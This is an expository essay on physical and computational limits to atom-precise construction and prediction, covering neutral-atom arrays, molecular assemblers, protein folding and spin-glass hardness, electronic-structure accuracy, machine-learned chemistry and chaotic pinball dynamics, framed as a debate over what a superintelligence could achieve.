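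Nobody chose the arrangement of atoms in either of the two largest arrays. To make a chosen pattern, researchers first photograph the array, and software then assigns atoms to sites. In *AI-Enabled Rapid Assembly of Thousands of Defect-Free Neutral Atom Arrays*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) moved all their atoms at once by changing the hologram in about 20 small steps. A neural network calculated each new hologram, and a whole round took less than 60 milliseconds. The best of 1,000 runs filled 2,024 of 2,025 sites. Two rounds typically filled 99.6 per cent of the sites, leaving about eight gaps. *Parallel Omnidirectional Atom Rearrangement with Dynamic Holograms* (2026) reports a pattern of 2,078 sites with seven defects.

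Going faster is difficult because each new trap has to overlap the old one, and if the step is too big, the atom heats up and escapes. Each round also includes taking a photograph, processing it and waiting for equipment, which took 78.6 milliseconds in an experiment by Sturm's team in Darmstadt. The team moved up to 38 atoms at once along a line, cutting the time spent on moves for a 1,024-atom pattern from 88.1 to 9.6 milliseconds, but this only nearly halved the length of each round.

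Stray gas molecules eventually knock even resting atoms out of their traps, and the more atoms there are, the sooner this spoils the pattern. An atom in the Manetsch array lasted 23 minutes on average, but the array held 6,139 atoms, so it lost one about every fifth of a second. Very cold chamber walls help, because stray gas freezes onto them. *Defect-free arrays at the thousand-atom scale in a 4-K cryogenic environment* (Lim, Mamann and colleagues, 2026) reports lifetimes of up to 80 minutes, though the strong lasers needed for a large array warmed the walls and cut this to about 33 minutes. *A cryogenic neutral-atom platform with full optical access and 2-hour trap lifetime* (2026) reports a further improvement.

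Lim's team used the cold chamber to fill a pattern of 1,024 sites, leaving about three gaps on average, and just over one run in ten came out perfect. If atoms are lost independently and the error rate stays the same, a pattern ten times larger would come out perfect about once in ten billion runs.

Inspecting the atoms causes some errors, whereas repeated inspection of the quartz wall promised to remove errors with almost no extra effort. The light for each photograph in Lim's experiment knocked out about 0.15 per cent of the atoms, or one or two in 1,024. The Darmstadt team ran up to 12 rounds of inspection and repair on its largest pattern, but each atom had about a 1.5 per cent chance of being lost in each round. New gaps opened while the tweezers filled old ones, and the supply of spare atoms ran down. The team photographed one perfect array of 1,024 atoms, but the fullest array in a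 run typically had 99.3 per cent of its sites filled. Better equipment can reduce these losses. In the Manetsch array, each photograph removed only about one atom in 9,500.

Stacking layers is harder still because a tweezer holds an atom more weakly along the beam than across it, so an atom that moves between layers may slip out. Lin and colleagues therefore rearranged atoms only within each layer and filled 1,077 of 1,083 sites in a block of three layers. *Fast, parallel, three-dimensional rearrangement of atom arrays using superpositions of elementary holograms* (2026) presents a method for moving atoms in all three dimensions. In a test on a flat pattern of 100 sites, half of the runs produced a perfect arrangement.

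Optical traps also can't hold atoms closely enough to make a solid. Because a laser beam has a minimum width, these traps are several micrometres apart, more than 10,000 times the distance between neighbouring SiO₂ units in quartz. At a spacing of 5 micrometres, the wall's 2.7 × 10²⁸ units would fill a cube 15 kilometres across. The 11,000-atom array uses about 0.67 milliwatts of light per trap, so holding all the wall's units would take roughly a twentieth of the Sun's output. Chemical bonds hold the atoms of a solid together without a power supply.

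### Moving atoms inside a crystal

The largest arrangement of chosen atoms, from 2026, uses those bonds. Julian Klein of MIT and colleagues aimed an electron beam at a crystal of chromium sulphide bromide about 13 nanometres thick and pushed chromium atoms out of their usual sites into empty spaces nearby. In about 40 minutes, they made more than 40,000 defects, each consisting of a displaced atom and the gap it left. They worked at room temperature, and the pattern survives in air.

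Electron beams normally break bonds at random. The physics software project Questaal (2026), some of whose contributors worked on the experiment, explains why this crystal is different. A moving chromium atom keeps one of its bonds to sulphur and swaps three others for bonds to bromine, so it can change places without damaging the structure around it. The beam must hit within 20 trillionths of a metre of its target, about a tenth of the width of an atom. The electrons needed to keep checking the aim with full images would damage the crystal, so the operators wrote software that locates each column of atoms from very few electrons.

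The researchers moved 40,000 atoms but made far fewer separate choices. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose microscope they used, says the beam spent about a second at each location. At that rate it could visit about 2,400 locations in the forty minutes, moving about 17 atoms at each. The beam shifts a whole column of chromium atoms through the depth of the crystal, and Frances Ross, a senior member of the team, compares the method to a photocopier. The block they worked on, 150 nanometres by 100 by 13, contains about nine million atoms. The beam moved fewer than one in 200 of them, and the rest stayed where they were when the crystal grew.

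| Experiment | Atoms in the pattern | Time | Typical gaps | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2,024 at best | 60 ms a round | 0.4% | – |
| Sturm and colleagues | 1,024 | about 1 s for 12 rounds | 0.7% | 10 s per atom |
| Lim and colleagues | 1,024 | 3.5 s for two rounds | 0.3% | 33 minutes per atom |
| Klein's electron beam | over 40,000 moved | 40 minutes | – | stable in air |

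The quartz wall has about 7 × 10²³ times as many units as Klein's pattern has defects. At 17 atoms a second, one microscope would need 50 billion billion years to place the wall's units. Ludwig Bartels, an expert on needle methods who was not involved, told Physics World that the work was an order of magnitude beyond what had been possible. He did not expect anyone to make computer chips this way.

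The record has grown from 35 atoms to 40,000 in 37 years, or about ten doublings. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would match the wall in nearly 300 years. There is no particular reason to expect the trend to continue, and machines that could build copies of themselves would make it irrelevant.

### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). An assembler would hold reactive molecules and press them against a workpiece exactly where the designer wanted each to form a bond. Given the right instructions, it could make almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

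Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this could not work. A single assembler would be slow, but assemblers that copied themselves could overcome that, so his main objections were about chemistry. A reaction typically involves between 5 and 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley said that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit in the space, and some would stick to the atoms they were moving and be unable to release them.

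Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. The tool would be a molecule with a reactive group at its tip, and the position of the tip would determine where the group reacted. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, make precise products without gripping every atom. In a published 2003 exchange, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Drexler said that his machines would work in a vacuum. Smalley still thought that two molecules pushed together would react in whatever way was energetically favourable, regardless of where the machine pushed them.

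Experiments have shown that a machine can make at least some bonds by positioning atoms and molecules, which supports Drexler on the narrower point. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used a needle to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom. In 2003 a group in Osaka pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put one back using only mechanical force. But Drexler's assembler would have to do this for nearly any structure, billions of times, with a suitable tool for every kind of step, and these experiments are far too simple to test that. Smalley's doubts about a general assembler are therefore still reasonable, even though his argument about fingers doesn't apply to Drexler's design.

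### Trying it on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle took up Drexler's programme in the early 2000s. They planned to build machine parts from diamond, which is stiff and strong, by placing carbon atoms mechanically. Under their schedule, commercial "nanofactories" would be on sale by 2030.

Most of their project consisted of calculations. The tool designed in one study carried a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms and pressed them onto a diamond surface. The pair bonded readily because contact lowered the energy by about 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool took about 5 eV, which a machine could supply, but pulling the carbon off with it took less energy than leaving the carbon behind. The carbon stayed on the surface in only one of five simulated attempts. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. In the project's later simulations, the germanium tool succeeded every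 time, though it is hard to see why the less favourable outcome would always occur. The tools would also have reacted with one another if they touched, so a factory would have had to keep them apart.

The only experimental group in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, began work in 2008. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface can restore the needle's sharp tip, but on diamond the researchers had to move the needle to a metal sample, restore the tip there and move it back. Without clear images, they could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon, where they flipped a pair of surface atoms back and forth. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

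People who expect superintelligence often reply that this record is weak evidence of what it could do. A handful of researchers with modest funding tried one material and gave up on it within a year. A far more capable designer might notice patterns in existing data that humans have missed, find ways to simulate the chemistry with less computation, or choose an easier material. It might also ask a laboratory for the one measurement that would settle a question. In a similar thought experiment, ten thousand excellent engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think could probably invent a great deal without ever entering a laboratory.

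Whether an optimiser could invent an assembler depends on whether the existing data contain the answer. The Nottingham group had many calculations for the tool, but its experiments failed because of the way diamond wears down needles. If nobody has measured the relevant behaviour, and simulating it accurately would take too much computation, more thought may only produce a longer list of designs that might work. The optimiser would then have to run experiments. These take time however clever it is, though it could run many at once and choose them better than people do.

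The human record is therefore weak evidence that diamond assemblers are impossible, and better evidence that building one would take a lot of laboratory work. The reply does not show that such assemblers are possible either. Klein's experiment suggests that the choice of material matters a great deal, since the researchers think the way chromium binds in their crystal probably helped them. A designer free to choose any useful material has many more chances to succeed than one limited to diamond.

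### How cells make precise things in bulk

Cells already build with molecular precision and in enormous numbers. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms and can copy itself in 20 minutes in good conditions. But no two bacteria match atom for atom. Most of their atoms belong to water molecules that drift freely, and although the cell controls which atoms bond to each other in its large molecules, it doesn't fix each atom's position.

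Much of this works by self-assembly, in which parts find their places through random motion. In 2006 Paul Rothemund mixed a strand of DNA about 7,000 letters long with more than 200 short strands, each designed to stick to particular stretches of it. When the mixture cooled, the long strand folded into the intended shape, such as a smiling face about 100 nanometres wide, and a single drop produced billions of copies. A badly matched strand binds weakly, so heat shakes it loose and a better match can replace it. The method depends on the intended shape having lower energy than the alternatives.

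Cells add a second kind of correction, which uses energy. Suppose the right part binds more strongly than the wrong one by an energy E. A single test based on this difference has an error rate of about e^(−E/kT). In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a cell can use energy to test the same part again, which can reduce the error rate to e^(−2E/kT). If one test lets through one error in 100, two can let through as few as one in 10,000.

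DNA copying shows how well repeated checks work. Before any checks, the copying enzyme inserts about one wrong letter in 100,000. A wrong letter fits badly and slows the enzyme down, which gives another part of the enzyme time to cut it off before the next letter covers it. This proofreading reduces the error rate to about one in ten million. Other enzymes then repair mismatches in the finished strand, which lowers the rate to one in a billion or better. Copying the six billion letters in a human cell would therefore produce about 60,000 errors without any checks, 600 with proofreading and a handful at most after repair.

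These methods can't check the isotope pattern in the quartz wall, because E is close to zero for silicon-28 and silicon-30. A builder could deliver the two isotopes in chemically distinguishable carrier molecules, but once the carriers had detached, a wrong atom would fit the crystal just as well as the right one.

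## Protein folding and quantum chemistry: hard in general, often solved in practice

The self-assembly of DNA and proteins suggests that an optimiser could avoid a hard search by building a physical system whose ground state encodes the answer, letting it settle, and reading the answer off. This method often fails because the system can get stuck before it reaches its ground state.

### Spin glasses

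A spin glass is a magnetic material in which neighbouring atoms affect each other in conflicting ways. Copper with a little manganese mixed in is one example. In the standard model, the atoms sit on a regular grid, and each acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up or down. Some neighbouring pairs have less energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. The total energy is

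E = −(the sum of J × s₁ × s₂ over all neighbouring pairs)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two spins in a pair, each +1 for up or −1 for down. J is +1 if the pair has less energy when aligned, −1 if it has less when opposed, and 0 if the two don't affect each other.

Often no arrangement satisfies every pair. Take four spins at the corners of a square, where three sides favour alignment and the fourth favours opposition. Satisfying the first three sides makes all four spins point the same way, which leaves the fourth side unsatisfied. A cube of 1,000 spins has 2,700 neighbouring pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and its ground state is an arrangement with the fewest unsatisfied pairs.

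In *On the computational complexity of ising spin glass models* (1982), Francisco Barahona gave a fast method for finding the ground state of a flat grid with no magnetic field. He also proved that the problem is NP-hard for a flat grid in a magnetic field and for any three-dimensional grid.

A puzzle about teams gives a sketch of the three-dimensional result. Each person in a group has exactly three rivals, and an organiser wants to split the group into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite sides. This problem is NP-hard. In the spin-glass version, each person has one spin, which is up for the first team and down for the second, and a path of spins through the grid connects each pair of rivals. One link on each path favours opposition and the rest favour alignment. All links outside the paths have J = 0.

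The spins between two rivals can satisfy every link in their path if the rivals are on opposite teams, but at least one link stays unsatisfied if they are on the same team. The ground state therefore has the fewest pairs of rivals on the same team, and a fast way to find it would quickly solve the organiser's problem. The construction needs the third dimension because the paths have to pass over and under one another.

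Folding is also hard in simplified models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids. One popular model reduces the 20 common kinds of amino acid to two, those that repel water and those that don't, and lays the chain along the lines of a cubic grid. The energy falls each time two water-repelling units that aren't consecutive in the chain sit side by side. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold in this model is NP-hard. They showed how to encode any bin-packing problem, which asks whether items of various sizes fit into a given set of bins, as a chain whose water-repelling units can fill a perfect cube only if the items fit.

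### Soap films between glass plates

None of these proofs predicts what a real material will do, and some people have suggested that nature is better at such problems than computers are. Their favourite example is the soap film. A Steiner tree is the shortest network of lines connecting a set of points, where the lines may also meet at junctions between the points. Finding one is NP-hard. But if you put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, a film forms between the pegs and surface tension shortens it.

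In 2004 Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor argued that P = NP. They reasoned that soap films form Steiner trees quickly and that an ordinary computer can simulate soap films without much slowdown, so an ordinary computer can also find Steiner trees quickly.

The claim about the films is the weak step. If four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 centimetres wide and 3 high, the shortest network connecting them has a horizontal line in the middle that forks at each end, and is 9.2 centimetres long. A second network has a vertical line in the middle and is 9.9 centimetres long. The second network is a local minimum, meaning that any small change makes it longer even though a shorter network exists. A film that forms in that shape will stay there, because to reach the shorter one it would first have to stretch into an X with a length of 10 centimetres. Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems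 and Physical Reality*, compares this to a rock that stays in a mountain crevice, although it could get lower by rolling up and over the edge.

Aaronson tested whether soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, after a commenter on an internet newsgroup offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which the films failed. Using two glass plates, copper rods as pegs and a tub of soapy water, he tried published test problems with three to seven pegs. The film usually found the shortest network with three or four pegs, but did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce two different networks, and sometimes the film didn't connect all the pegs. Some films started in a poor shape and improved over about ten seconds, and Aaronson expected this to take longer with more pegs.

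Seven pegs is a tiny problem, and a careful experimenter with better equipment might do well at that size. Reversing Bringsjord and Taylor's argument gives a more general reason for doubt. If an ordinary computer can quickly simulate a physical process, that process can't quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

*Simulating Ising Spin Glasses on a Quantum Computer* explains that below a certain temperature, a three-dimensional spin glass can also get stuck in a local minimum and never reach its ground state. Ordinary glass gets stuck in the same way. Silicon dioxide has less energy as quartz than as glass, but if the molten material cools too fast to crystallise, its atoms stay in a disordered arrangement that can last for millions of years.

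Slower cooling helps because heat can shake a system out of a shallow local minimum. The quantum adiabatic algorithm is a related method. It starts a system in an easy ground state, then gradually changes the forces on it until the ground state encodes the solution to a hard problem. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its ground state throughout. Aaronson describes 3-SAT problems, built by other researchers, for which the change must take exponentially long, at least when it happens at a steady rate. In these problems, most starting points lead towards an arrangement that meets nearly all the conditions, and very few lead to the one that meets them all. Other researchers have built problems that this algorithm solves quickly and slow cooling does not.

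### Why real proteins fold anyway

Proteins seem to be a counterexample. American Scientist (1998) describes a puzzle that Cyrus Levinthal posed some thirty years earlier: a typical protein has so many possible shapes that trying them all would take eons. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the protein would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion shapes a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

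A protein doesn't have to try every shape, because partly correct folds usually have less energy than incorrect ones and lead towards the finished shape. But most possible chains of amino acids don't behave like this. Aaronson thinks proteins probably evolved specifically to avoid local minima, since an organism that relied on a protein with an unpredictable shape would be at a disadvantage. Natural selection kept the chains that happened to fold well and discarded the others, so it never had to solve the general folding problem.

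The exceptions fit this explanation. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, can settle into a second, harmful shape. Many larger proteins fold reliably only with help from other proteins called chaperones, which keep them from clumping together. Aaronson sees no particular reason why a protein designed to encode a hard 3-SAT problem should fold as fast or as reliably as a natural one.

Human designers use the same freedom. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. The researchers could do this without knowing how an arbitrary chain folds, because they only had to find one chain that had much less energy in the shape they wanted than in other shapes, and then check in the laboratory that it folded that way.

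### The cost of an exact answer about electrons

An optimiser that designs a new material also has to predict how the material will behave, and most of the material's properties depend on its electrons. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons, the Schrödinger equation, for about a century, but they usually can't solve it exactly.

To see why, we can divide the space around an atom into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. The state of one electron is then a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Two electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the other is. Their joint state therefore needs a number for every pair of points, or a million in all. In general, the state of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction needs K³ᴺ numbers.

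| System | Electrons | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 1 | 1,000 |
| Helium atom | 2 | 1 million |
| Carbon atom | 6 | 10¹⁸ |
| Water molecule | 10 | 10³⁰ |
| One SiO₂ unit | 30 | 10⁹⁰ |
| Repeating cell of quartz | 90 | 10²⁷⁰ |

Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers repeat. For the SiO₂ unit, removing the repeats cuts the list from 10⁹⁰ numbers to about 5 × 10⁶⁵, which is still far too many to store in any memory. That many are needed just to write down one state, before searching for the one with the lowest energy.

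Chemists have much better methods than a grid. For small molecules, the method they usually treat as their standard of accuracy takes computing time that grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long. For solids they mostly use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density, the average electric charge at each point. On the same grid, the density is a list of 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are, and the computing time for a standard calculation grows only as N³.

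In principle this gives the exact energy. But nobody knows a usable exact form of one term in the formula, the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid each other. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to compute the exact functional would also quickly solve problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Like the proof about spin glasses, theirs concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a functional that works well on the materials people care about.

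Researchers choose among hundreds of approximations to the exchange-correlation functional. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls this term the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in such simulations. A researcher can add points to a grid until the answer stops changing, but an approximate functional has no equivalent setting, and nobody can say in advance how large its error will be for a new material.

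### How far off the approximations are

The band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, is a good test. It determines which light a solar cell absorbs and what colour an LED emits. A gap of 2.4 eV gives green light, 2.7 eV gives blue and 3.0 eV gives violet, so an error of 0.3 eV is enough to predict the wrong colour.

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, two of the best density functionals had average errors of 0.58 and 0.82 eV. The best version of GW, a more computationally demanding method that calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, had an average error of 0.30 eV, which would be 11 per cent for a blue LED.

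The computing time for GW grows as N⁴, which rules it out for many materials even though N⁴ counts as fast in complexity theory. Suppose a calculation on 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW. For 10,000 electrons, DFT would take about two years and GW 19,000 years. Großmann's team tried its best version of GW only on materials with up to six atoms in their repeating cell, a limit that would exclude quartz, which has nine. The calculations finished for 101 of the 171 materials, and most of the others ran out of memory or time. The whole project used several million processor-hours.

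A calculation can be accurate partly because its errors happen to cancel. The best method gives diamond a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. Ignoring atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, makes the calculated gap too high, but another of the method's approximations lowers the result by nearly as much. In copper chloride, nothing cancels this second error, and the method gives 2.84 eV instead of 3.4 eV.

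### Whether thought alone could design a new material

Some sceptics about superintelligence conclude from this that an AI could not invent a new technology by thought alone and have it work the first time. An exact calculation is impossible for any useful material, they argue, so even a perfect reasoner has to approximate, and it can't fully predict the errors in its approximations. A new technology also depends on many properties at once, and some, such as how easily electrons move through the material or where impurities settle, are much harder to calculate than a band gap. If a design relies on ten independent predictions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being good enough, the whole design works about one time in ten. The AI would therefore need experiments, as with the diamond assembler.

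The sceptics add that better calculation can't supply facts about a particular sample. Adding one boron atom for every 100,000 silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity about a thousand times better. Someone who doesn't know how much boron a block of silicon contains can't calculate its conductivity, even with an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for pure silicon. Some systems, such as a pinball table, also magnify small errors until a forecast is useless.

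The argument is sound for the standard it sets, which is a guarantee of 1 per cent accuracy for every possible material. Hardness results concern worst-case guarantees of this kind, but a designer needs only one material that works. The figure of one in ten also assumes that the designer commits to a single design. With twenty independent designs, each with a one in ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 90 per cent, though finding out which one takes an experiment.

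Nobody knows how much better the approximations could get. Physicists have improved them steadily for decades, and today's best are probably not the best possible. But sceptics can fairly answer that some properties may never have an approximation that is both fast and accurate.

### AlphaFold's way round the equations

The most common reply to the sceptics is AlphaFold. Before 2020, people argued in much the same way that the true equations for proteins were hopeless to solve and the approximations were poor. That year AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the width of a carbon atom and was far smaller than any other team's error.

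AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without solving the Schrödinger equation or simulating the chain as it folds. It first collects related proteins from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change at one often does damage unless the other changes to fit. The network combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 measured structures, and outputs a position for each atom. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is, which partly answers the complaint that nobody knows the size of the errors.

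So even if one form of a problem is hard, the answer somebody wants may not be hard to find. Berger and Leighton's proof covers every chain, including those no organism would make. AlphaFold deals mainly with chains that evolution has selected because they fold well, and it can use the evolutionary record to predict how they fold.

The same facts limit what we can infer from AlphaFold about new materials. Its training data took researchers around the world about fifty years to collect, mostly by growing crystals of each protein and measuring how they scattered X-rays. A new class of materials has no such data and no evolutionary relatives, and AlphaFold is less accurate even for proteins with few known relatives. Besides the right shape, a machine part made of protein would need the right stiffness and perhaps the right electrical properties, which AlphaFold doesn't predict.

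The sceptics' best answer is therefore that AlphaFold replaced calculation with a large stock of earlier experiments. That answer holds for chemistry in general only if a network cannot learn from data that are easier to obtain than measurements.

### Machine-learned chemistry in 2025 and 2026

For small molecules it can. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, present Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that replaces the unknown term in DFT. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from slow, accurate calculations rather than laboratory measurements.

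Chemists measure such energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) and call an error below 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy". One test uses the energy needed to separate a small molecule into atoms. Skala's average error was 1.23 kcal/mol on 200 molecules and 0.92 on the 183 molecules whose electrons are easier to describe. On a broader collection of 55 tests, its weighted error was 2.8, against 3.23 for the best of the established functionals in the comparison, which need more computation. The training data excluded all the test molecules except the very smallest, so the results don't just reflect memorised answers.

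Skala can still make large errors. Its average error for the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms was 8.2 kcal/mol, compared with 2.4 for a functional from the 1990s. Even small errors in energy can cause large errors in predicted reaction speeds, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. Skala's average error on one standard set of barriers was 1.75 kcal/mol, and an error of that size changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 19.

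Solids are harder because they lack a good source of training data. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, trained a network to imitate GW calculations for materials a few atoms thick. It matched the electron energies from a simple version of GW to within 0.029 eV on average, and those from a fuller version to within 0.042 eV. A prediction took 3 seconds on a single machine with graphics processors, while the original calculation took 42 minutes on 256 ordinary ones. But the researchers both trained and tested the network against GW, so wherever GW is wrong about a real material, the network will be wrong too.

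The alternative is to learn from measurements. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, collected 752 materials with reliable measured band gaps and trained a network to predict the error in DFT calculations of the gap. On materials it had not seen, the corrected gaps were still off by 0.45 to 0.47 eV on average. The correction halved the error for the functional that needs less computation of the two they tried. On another set of 132 materials, some of which were in the training data, the corrected error for that functional was 0.41 eV, compared with 0.28 eV for a GW method that takes at least a thousand times as much computation.

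| Method | What it predicts | Average error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading density functionals | Band gaps | 0.58 and 0.82 eV | Measurements |
| Best version of GW | Band gaps | 0.30 eV | Measurements |
| Learned correction to DFT | Band gaps | 0.45–0.47 eV | Measurements |
| Network that imitates GW | Electron energies | 0.03–0.04 eV | GW calculations |
| Skala | Energy to split small molecules | 0.05 eV (1.23 kcal/mol) | Slower calculations |

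More data would probably help, but only if it is reliable. When Carvalho's team added thousands of less reliable measurements, the network did worse. Where the literature gave several values for the same material, they typically differed by 0.1 to 0.2 eV, and we can't show that a network is more accurate than the measurements used to check it.

For small molecules made of common elements, the optimists were right that a network could avoid the heavy computation that the exact equations require, and it didn't need an archive of experiments. For band gaps in solids, the sceptics' position has held up so far. The best learned correction needs less computation than GW but is no more accurate, and no existing method is both accurate enough and fast enough to generate a large training set. That could change quickly if someone finds such a method.

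### When the optimiser can run experiments

Another reply to the sceptics is that an optimiser can measure a material instead of relying on calculation alone. The developers of blue LEDs used gallium nitride, whose band gap is about 3.4 eV, and mixed in indium to lower it, without calculating the gap to within 1 per cent. Suppose a calculation predicts the right mixture for blue light to within 0.3 eV either way. A laboratory can make an LED in the middle of that range, look at its colour, and discard the half of the range that must be wrong. After four such tests the remaining error is about 0.02 eV, less than 1 per cent of the gap. A few cheap measurements can therefore achieve an accuracy that no calculation can guarantee for a new material.

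When one plan can't work, a superintelligence would sometimes think of another. But a claim that a particular target is within reach needs a reason to expect an easier route to it, because the same reply could be made about any target. For the blue LED, the reason was a material that people could already make, with a gap that changed smoothly as they altered the mixture.

Rough calculations can also save a lot of laboratory time by narrowing down which materials to make. Carvalho's team looked at 73 materials whose measured band gaps fall between 1.0 and 1.5 eV, a good range for solar cells. The corrected calculations put only 31 of them in that range, which is poor as a final answer but useful as a filter. If one candidate in a hundred is suitable, and the filter passes 42 per cent of the suitable ones and 5 per cent of the rest, about one in thirteen of the materials that pass will be suitable.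 The laboratory would then have to make about 13 materials, instead of 100, to find a suitable one.

Accurate calculations can also help identify errors in experimental values. One experiment measured a gap of 4.8 eV in barium oxide, while the best method in the Großmann comparison gave 4.07. Two older experiments had found values close to 4.1, and the sample that gave 4.8 had carbonate on its surface, which may have distorted the result. For beryllium selenide, the calculation gave 3.98 eV against a reported 5.5. A later experiment had found about 3.8, and the 5.5 seems to be the value of a different gap in the same material.

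An optimiser that runs its own experiments also has to interpret them correctly. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists reviewed the data and argued that none of the compounds was new, and that the mistake arose partly because the software had misread its X-ray measurements. The robots had mixed and heated the powders much faster than people could, but human experts needed months of checking to find out what the robots had made.

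## Steering a pinball: how much control a little information buys

An optimiser that can run experiments is still limited by how precisely it can measure, and some forecasts need more precision than any instrument could provide. A pinball follows simple geometric rules, but nobody can predict where it will be after a few dozen bounces. More computing power doesn't help, because the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the ball started. A player who can nudge the ball along the way needs much less precise measurements.

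### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, reduces the game to three discs at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has radius R = 2 centimetres, and the gaps between discs have length L = 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Imagine two launches on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The balls hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, where the edge faces in slightly different directions. If they hit it nearly head-on, those directions differ by an angle of d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are 2dL/R apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger:

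error after n bounces ≥ 5ⁿ × error at the start

A glancing hit magnifies the error more. If the ball strikes the disc at 60 degrees from head-on, the factor is 10.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if two balls start an atom's width apart, one could hit the middle of a disc that the other misses.

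Heninger argues that nobody could prepare the ball more precisely than this, even in principle. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes. But the uncertainty in velocity is smaller for heavier objects, and a pinball weighs about 80 grams. If the ball takes a twentieth of a second to cross each gap, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom.

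| Error at the start | Bounces until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres, the rough quantum limit | 22 |

So Heninger's limit is too low, but the correction adds only ten bounces. On a real table, the roughness of the ball and discs would ruin the forecast long before quantum mechanics did.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the argument to chaotic systems in general, where small errors grow exponentially. They argue that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system doesn't give even an approximate forecast for long. After about ten days, they say, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Their argument is a reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because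 it knew every force and the position of every object.

A forecaster also has to account for everything that might disturb the system. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) reports two estimates by the physicist Michael Berry. People standing near a billiard table exert enough gravity to make the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. In a box of gas, the pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules' paths unpredictable after about fifty collisions. No known material blocks gravity, so the forecaster would have to know where all these objects were.

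The average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Stockholm on a given day next summer, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson add that for some chaotic systems even the averages can't be predicted, because the system's long-run behaviour changes unpredictably or depends on how it started.

### Correcting the ball after each bounce

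Good pinball players still beat bad ones. As Heninger explains, professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable AI planner would likewise choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

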